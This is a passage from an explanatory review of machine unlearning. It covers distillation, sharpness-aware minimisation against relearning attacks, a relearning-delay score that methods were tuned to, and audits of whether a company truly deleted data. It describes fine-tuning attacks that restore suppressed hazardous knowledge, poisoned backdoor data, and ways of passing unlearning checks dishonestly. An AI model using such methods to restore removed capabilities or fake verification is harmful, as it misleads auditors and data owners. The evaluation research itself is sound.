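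A developer with an ordinary trained model can try distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs. The earlier copying experiment suggests the copy should start from random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a method that does this. It suppresses the unwanted material with ordinary unlearning, then trains a new network from random weights to copy the suppressed model's output probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text.

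The fresh network never had the old weights, so it can learn the unwanted material only from what the suppressed model still reveals. The first step therefore has to suppress that material well. In a test where models were meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten skills and 62% on the others. Another method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain about forgotten material, left 1.3% on the forgotten skills and 80% on the others. The copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the copy made with the other method. A model that still paraphrases forgotten facts, as NPO did on TOFU, would presumably pass them on to its copy.

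Training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one only partly:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

The copy starts from the suppressed model when α = 0 and from scratch when α and β are both 1. A higher α makes relearning harder but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labeling all of it.

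The saving is useful but modest, and that comparison used small models and very broad skills. In the language experiment, a 100-million-parameter model had to forget Korean, which made up half of its training data. Forgetting a language is quite different from forgetting one person's address or a laboratory technique.

The results on WMDP were weaker. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, and set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks the weights without adding noise. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained the copy too little, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That seems likely, but they haven't shown that longer training would fix it. They also had no retrained Gemma for comparison.

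Developers often distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. Unlearning before that step would add little cost, so unlearning and then distilling may be the most practical option for an existing model. There is still little evidence that this removes specific facts from a large model, and what there is comes from the method's designers.

### Training a model to resist relearning

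Other methods edit the existing weights but try to make forgetting harder to reverse. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small push on the weights. They use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights θ where forgetting survives the worst push δ of a limited size ρ:

minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss(θ)

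Here a low forget loss means successful forgetting, and λ sets the importance of the retain set. Finding the exact worst push would take too long, so SAM approximates it as

δ = ρ × g ÷ ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the forget loss. This is a step of length ρ in the direction that undoes forgetting fastest. SAM then updates the weights using the gradient at the shifted point, so that the model also forgets in the area around its current weights.

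The table shows Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after retraining on small samples of the forget data. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored about 64%.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM clearly slows recovery, but these results are good evidence that it doesn't remove the knowledge, because sixty examples are too few to supply the missing answers. Some of the recovery could come from shortcuts such as choosing the longest option, but 55% is well above the accuracy that shortcut gives. Fan and colleagues compare their models with the original, not with a retrained one. The unlearning also lowered MMLU accuracy to 44% with NPO and 42% with SAM, compared with about 58% for the original Zephyr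 in other studies.

Other researchers have since tested SAM against a stronger attack. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes language and arithmetic experiments that retrained models for up to 500 steps. The models were protected by either SAM or RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Both defences weakened considerably. The researchers were promoting a competing method, but their result is consistent with other evidence. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing defences of this kind.

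Slow relearning would be weak evidence of removal even if it lasted longer, because the model may have become harder to train without losing the information. At least one method explicitly trains the model to relearn slowly, so methods can overfit to the relearning test too.

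## What safeguards have been proposed, and can they be gamed too?

Designers can tune a method to pass any test they know about, including a relearning test. Some proposed safeguards therefore hide part of the test from designers. Others require researchers to state exactly what they claim, so that success at an easy task isn't mistaken for success at a harder one. Many of these proposals come from Thaker and colleagues.

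### Hiding part of the test

To counter overfitting to the test questions, Thaker and colleagues want benchmarks to use several question formats and to hold back some questions in formats the designers have never seen. Held-out questions in a familiar format, like GEMMU's, catch a method that makes the model fail only on particular questions. A new format can also catch a method that makes the model fail only on one type of question. For example, earlier work found that the model unlearned on sentence completions about Harry Potter still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

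The main drawback of hidden questions is that someone has to keep them secret, run every entry and write replacements, because designers can tune on questions once they are public. Hidden questions also can't fix a scoring formula that rewards refusal, because a model that refuses to discuss a subject will do so in any question format.

Having outsiders choose the tests guards against biased selection, because designers may favour attacks their method withstands, perhaps unintentionally. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition chose the attacks and didn't reveal them. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for individual deletion requests. A trusted third party gets access to the model and checks it on behalf of the data's owner, even if the company has since fine-tuned it or pruned some of its weights. The company has to agree to this access, which it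 may not want to do.

### Stating the claim

Thaker and colleagues recommend specifying the exact data to forget, so that designers have a target other than the test questions. This rules out many requests that people care about, such as removing everything a model knows about bioweapons. They would call such tasks "censorship" or "alignment" and keep "unlearning" for removing the influence of known training data. Using separate names requires no computation and stops researchers from presenting output suppression as deletion, but it doesn't make any test harder to game.

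Comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data is the best protection against overfitting to a metric's formula, because the goal is then to match that model's score instead of getting the lowest score possible. To make retraining practical, Thaker and colleagues suggest focusing on data added by fine-tuning, as TOFU does. But such data also seems easier to remove than pretraining data, so researchers who followed this advice could become very good at the easier problem.

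When retraining is impossible, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a substitute, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the developer introduced the data. They would require authors to explain what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. A saved copy works well for data added late in training but is little use for documents mixed in from the start.

Thaker and colleagues also ask for a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. It could cover four things:

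- what kinds of question the attacker can ask
- whether the attacker can download the weights and train them further
- how much of the output a hosted model returns, and how many queries it allows
- whether the attacker still has access to the model from before unlearning

Stating a threat model makes it harder for authors to choose an attacker after seeing the results. It also helps prevent unfair tests, such as judging a filter by whether it stops someone who has the weights. But authors can still choose an unrealistically weak attacker from the start. Thaker and colleagues note that restricting access to the weights may be more realistic than restricting what people ask.

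They are wary of running every known attack on every method, whatever its threat model. Reporting several different kinds of evidence together still makes sense, since a trick that inflates one score may not inflate the others. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for abilities the model may have learned from the forget set, as well as for the set's contents. Their example is poisoned data, planted to make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. Refusing to answer questions about that data wouldn't remove the behaviour, and they report that existing methods often fail to remove it.

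### Testing one claim

Suppose a publisher fine-tunes an open language model on its archive and releases the weights. The archive includes twelve books by author X, who later withdraws permission. The publisher applies an unlearning method and announces that "this model has forgotten author X".

Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because the publisher may keep its reviews of X's books, and even a retrained model could then identify X and describe roughly what happens in the books. A testable version is that the twelve books no longer influence the model, even when someone has access to its weights.

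The testers first list every file that contains the books, including excerpts and duplicates. They retrain several models without those files, starting from the same open model. Outsiders write the questions and set the pass marks before seeing any results from the unlearned model. The testers also check that the original model answers questions about the books clearly better than the retrained models do. They can then run five tests.

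| Test | Control | Refutes the claim | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions about the books in several formats, some of which also ask about another author | Retrained models, same questions | A score far above or below the retrained models' scores | A similar score |
| Many attempts to continue passages from the books | Retrained models, same number of attempts | Long word-for-word passages that no retrained model produces | No more copying than in the retrained models |
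| Membership inference on passages from the books | Retrained models, and similar passages by X that were never in the archive | The test separates the two sets of passages much better than it does on the retrained models | It separates them about equally well |
| Rounding the weights, and separately retraining on six books and asking about the other six | Retrained models, same treatment | Far more or far less recovery | Similar recovery |
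| Probes for details of the books in the model's internal representations | Retrained models, same probes | The probes find far more or far less | They find about as much |

A large gap in either direction refutes the claim, but only a gap towards the original model suggests that the information is still there.

Suppose that after retraining on six books, the original model answers 78% of the questions about the other six, and five retrained models answer between 24% and 31%. If the unlearned model answers 60%, it has clearly kept some knowledge of the other six, provided they aren't sequels to the first six. If it answers 28%, it passes this test, but another attack might still succeed.

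A score of 33% would be hard to interpret. Even if the unlearned model were no different from n retrained ones, it would fall outside their range by chance with probability

2 ÷ (n + 1)

If a test rejects any model that scores outside the range of five retrained controls, it has a one-in-three chance of wrongly rejecting a correctly retrained model. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 controls, which is feasible only for small models or short fine-tuning runs. Running several tests increases the risk of a wrong rejection. If each of five independent tests wrongly rejects 5% of correctly retrained models, about 23% of those models will fail at least one test. Testers with only a few controls should therefore rely on large gaps between the unlearned model and the controls.

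If the publisher kept the weights private, it could make a weaker claim and drop the tests that require access to them. If it couldn't retrain, most results would neither confirm nor refute the claim. The passage test could still refute it, because no model would reproduce a whole page of a novel by chance.

### A relearning score that became a target

Recovery tests look harder to game than questions, but researchers have already built a method around one. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, introduce a score for how slowly a model relearns the forget set:

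relearning convergence delay = Σ (error on the forget set after each round of training − lowest achievable error)

If the error is 0.5 for ten rounds and then falls to its lowest value of zero, the delay is 5. In one comparison of image classifiers, the retrained model scored 44.9, random labelling 30.8, SCRUB 8.4 and simple fine-tuning on the retain set 4.3. This pattern makes sense because the retrained model had never learned from the forgotten images.

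Tran and Woo then designed a method to make the delay as long as possible. They start from an upper limit, which they prove for gradient descent on an idealised, bowl-shaped loss:

delay ≤ condition number × (current loss on the forget set − lowest possible loss)

The condition number is the loss's curvature in its steepest direction divided by its curvature in its flattest. When it is high, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. It can halve the remaining distance along the floor in 7 steps when the condition number is 10, but needs 693 steps when it is 1,000.

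Their method tries to increase both parts of the limit. It uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, and random noise to raise the condition number:

new weights = α × weights + (1 − α) × random weights − η × retain gradient + cη × forget gradient

Here η is the learning rate, c sets the strength of the gradient ascent, and α is slightly below 1. A higher condition number can obstruct relearning, slowing it without removing any information. But the noise may also remove information. With α at 0.9999, 37% of an original weight would remain after 10,000 steps, ignoring the effect of training. So slower relearning could result from removal, obstruction or both.

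The classifier results are encouraging. When the researchers removed a random 30% of the training images from a TinyImageNet classifier, the version with noise alone scored 50.8% on those images, close to the retrained model's 47.0%, while SCRUB scored 64.2%. The new methods also had long relearning delays, but those tests used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 or less. The researchers had trained this type of network at 0.01, and an attacker could choose a faster procedure than the one tested.

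The advantage disappeared when Tran and Woo tried to make an image generator forget nudity. They had to run the relearning test with Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adding noise and gradient ascent to existing methods slightly shortened the delay instead of lengthening it, from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for SalUn. After relearning, the models' images closely resembled the original model's.

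Tran and Woo attribute the result to Adam, which is plausible because adjusting each weight's step can help with the uneven curvature that slows gradient descent. But they changed the kind of model and the task as well as the training algorithm. Running Adam on the classifiers would show which change mattered.

A better way to tell removal from obstruction is to also train the unlearned and retrained models on new images of the same kind and difficulty as the forgotten ones. Suppose the retrained model has a delay of 40 on both sets, while the unlearned model has a delay of 40 on the forgotten images and 60 on the new ones. The unlearned model is harder to train in general, but it learns the forgotten images faster than the new ones, which suggests that it has kept some of their influence. The relearning score alone would indicate perfect forgetting, because both models have the same delay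 on the forgotten images.

This control would miss an obstacle that affects only the forgotten images. Testers could look for such an obstacle by trying several training algorithms and learning rates, or by freezing the network and training only a new final layer, which avoids any difficulty in training the layers below.

### When the company is dishonest

All these tests assume that the company cooperates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, suggest that it might not, because unlearning can make the model worse and takes computation. They note that accuracy, relearning time and membership tests don't account for dishonesty, and that the data's owner usually has no retrained model for comparison. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, considers a company that controls the training data, the logs and the final model, and could fine-tune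 that model just to pass the checks, which would be deliberate benchmark overfitting.

Researchers have developed two main ways to check whether a company has made its model unlearn data. In backdoor verification, data owners plant examples that teach the model a recognisable mistake. After asking the company to delete those examples, they test whether the model still makes the mistake. In reproducing verification, the company provides a log of the retraining, including the data and weights at each step, and a verifier repeats the steps.

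Zhang, Chen and colleagues show, with proofs and experiments, that a dishonest company can pass both checks and still keep information from the deleted records. The company has some freedom to choose which of the remaining records it uses at each step. If the deleted records guide those choices, they can still influence the new model.

Stricter checks of the log, such as cryptographic proofs and secure hardware, don't solve this. They can confirm that each step happened as recorded, but the steps here are genuine, and the problem is how the company chose the data. An auditor could remove much of the company's freedom to choose by supplying the random numbers that determine the order of the training data. Somebody would still have to check that the audited model is the one the public uses.

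Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make the more basic objection that nobody can prove a company didn't train on a record just by inspecting the final weights. Different datasets can produce the same weights, at least within the small error that verifiers must allow because computers round numbers differently. If unlearning only required weights that could have come from training without the record, a company might be able to leave its model unchanged and claim success.

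The problem has been compared to building a Lego castle from friends' bricks. One friend asks for a brick back, and another has lent an identical one that is still in the box. The builder could return the spare and leave the castle unchanged, and nobody could tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about its procedure. The company must use a procedure that would remove the data's influence and provide evidence that it ran that procedure correctly. Their argument is strongest against definitions based on a single set of weights. The ε and δ criterion for influence removal already covers all the models a procedure might produce, so it is largely a claim about the procedure. Testing the model is still useful. If the publisher's model recites a page of X's novel that no retrained model can produce, the claim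 fails even if the log looks correct.

An audit should therefore cover both the procedure and the model. Model tests may catch a duplicate of a book that the publisher forgot to list, while the log may show that the publisher never retrained. But logs can be very large. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would need 140 terabytes. The auditor may also see other people's records, which creates a new privacy problem.

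### Better benchmarks or proofs?

Dorna and colleagues believe shared benchmarks can drive progress despite their flaws. They expect unlearning methods to improve on the benchmarks while researchers keep testing and improving the metrics. They have released over 450 models for this purpose and accept that better metrics will need harder tests.

Some evidence supports this view. The NeurIPS competition produced methods that also worked on other data, and separate teams using different tests found extraction strength to be one of the more reliable metrics.

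Thaker and colleagues call existing benchmarks limited measures of progress at best and actively misleading at worst. They warn that a method could pass their own paired questions and still fail after some other change. Each repaired benchmark may therefore give designers a new target to tune for and still miss some failures. They argue that privacy-critical uses will need formal guarantees "beyond even exhaustive benchmarking", and they want more work on efficient exact unlearning. But they acknowledge that most provable methods are too slow or too limited in scale for large language models.

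They seem right that a benchmark score can't support a firm promise to author X. But better benchmarks are worth building, because they can show which claims are false.

Thaker and colleagues also recommend differential privacy, which limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model. This protects people before they ask for deletion, but the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a limit of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. If ε is 0.1, removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 100 records, the factor can be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Protecting an author with 100 documents would take much more noise, which could seriously harm the model.

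Thaker and colleagues hope for a definition that is less demanding than differential privacy or matching a retrained model. One candidate is the mutual information between the forgotten data and the unlearned model, which is close to the criterion Deeb and Roger use for single facts. Even with a proof, someone would have to identify the right data. A guarantee covering X's twelve books would not cover a pirated copy the publisher had missed.
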